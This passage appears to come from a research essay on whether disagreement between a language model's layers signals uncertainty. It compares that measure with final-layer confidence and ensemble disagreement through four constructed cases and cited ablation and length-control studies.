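None of these follow-ups repeats the test against accuracy, so the original result still lacks an independent replication.

The deep-thinking ratio result doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues' finding. They looked at one token, the chosen option in a multiple-choice question, while the ratio covers every token in a long answer. Late settling during the reasoning could help a model reach the right answer, and late settling of the answer itself could still be a weak warning of error.

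### Four constructed cases

The four invented cases below show how layer disagreement could miss uncertainty or give a misleading sign of it. The layer column and the coin's 50 percent are true by definition, but the other entries are conjecture.

| Case | Answer | Layer disagreement | Final-layer confidence | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconception | Wrong | Low | High | Low |
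| Rare fact retrieved late | Right | High | High | Depends on how many members learned it |
| Fair coin | Random | Zero | 50 percent | Zero if all members learned the odds |
| Unfamiliar input, settled early | Wrong | Low | High | High, unless members share the mistake |

Suppose the training data often contain the common misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and every layer gives Sydney as the answer. Separately trained networks would probably learn the same error from the same data, and even Kohli's models from different families sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. None of the three scores would then indicate a possible error.

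Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Palau, a rare fact. The top prediction in the early layers is Koror, the country's largest town, and in the last few layers it changes to the correct answer, Ngerulmud. Layer disagreement is high because the later layers corrected a mistake. If every ensemble member learned the fact, ensemble disagreement is low. If only some did, ensemble disagreement is high, and it should be, because the training data barely determined the answer even though this model got it right.

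How often models settle on facts this late is uncertain. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that knowledge depends mainly on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), a model has to recall two facts, a landmark's country and that country's capital. "Canberra" became the top answer at layer 27 of 34 with the logit lens but at layer 25 with another lens, so the apparent delay depends partly on which lens is used.

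If every layer gives a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads and 50 percent of tails, layer disagreement is zero, as the fourth test requires. But all three scores would be the same if the layers gave 50 percent because the model lacked the relevant knowledge, like the two networks that had never learned a region's capital. A real model's early layers also might not give even odds, since they may not yet have processed the question.

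Suppose a model is asked about a new species whose name resembles a familiar one, and its layers quickly settle on facts about the familiar species. Neither layer disagreement nor confidence would reveal the error. An ensemble might, as it did for confidently misclassified images in Xia and Bouganis's experiments, but its members could also make the same mistake, as with the bird mistaken for an airplane.

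Among the three cases with a definite answer, layer disagreement is high only for the correct one. These cases are deliberately difficult and don't show how often the score fails in practice.

### Doubt, difficulty or useful computation

Layers may disagree because the model lacks the knowledge to answer, because the question takes many steps, or because later layers are improving an early guess. The last two often occur together, but a computation with many steps can also end in a wrong answer.

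Final-layer confidence helps separate some of these cases. If the layers disagree and the final prediction is spread over several answers, the disagreement plausibly reflects uncertainty. If the layers disagree but the final prediction is confident, the late layers may have found the right answer, or they may have replaced a correct earlier answer with a wrong one, as in the "overthinking" errors of image classifiers.

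Researchers can test whether late updates are useful by removing those that changed the prediction and checking whether accuracy falls. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a related experiment that removed the direction of the answer token from the states at four depths. In a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 percent of cases on one benchmark, with the largest effect in late layers. Late computation therefore affected the answers, but to tell whether it helped, researchers would also need to count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

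Additional training, as in the fourth test, can help separate missing knowledge from difficulty. If layers disagree about Palau's capital because the fact is rare, more training should reduce the disagreement. Disagreement between layers on a long calculation might persist even when the model has learned every rule it needs, although practice could also shorten the calculation. Disagreement among separately trained copies of the model would give further evidence.

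All of these comparisons need to account for length and token type. *The First Token Knows* (2026) shows one way to do this for a confidence score. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score's correlation with answer length was between −0.13 and −0.16, but controlling for correctness brought it to −0.04 or closer to zero. The corresponding test for the deep-thinking ratio would check whether the ratio still predicts correctness after controlling for length. It should compare attempts at the same question and tokens of the same type, and use a rescaled readout.
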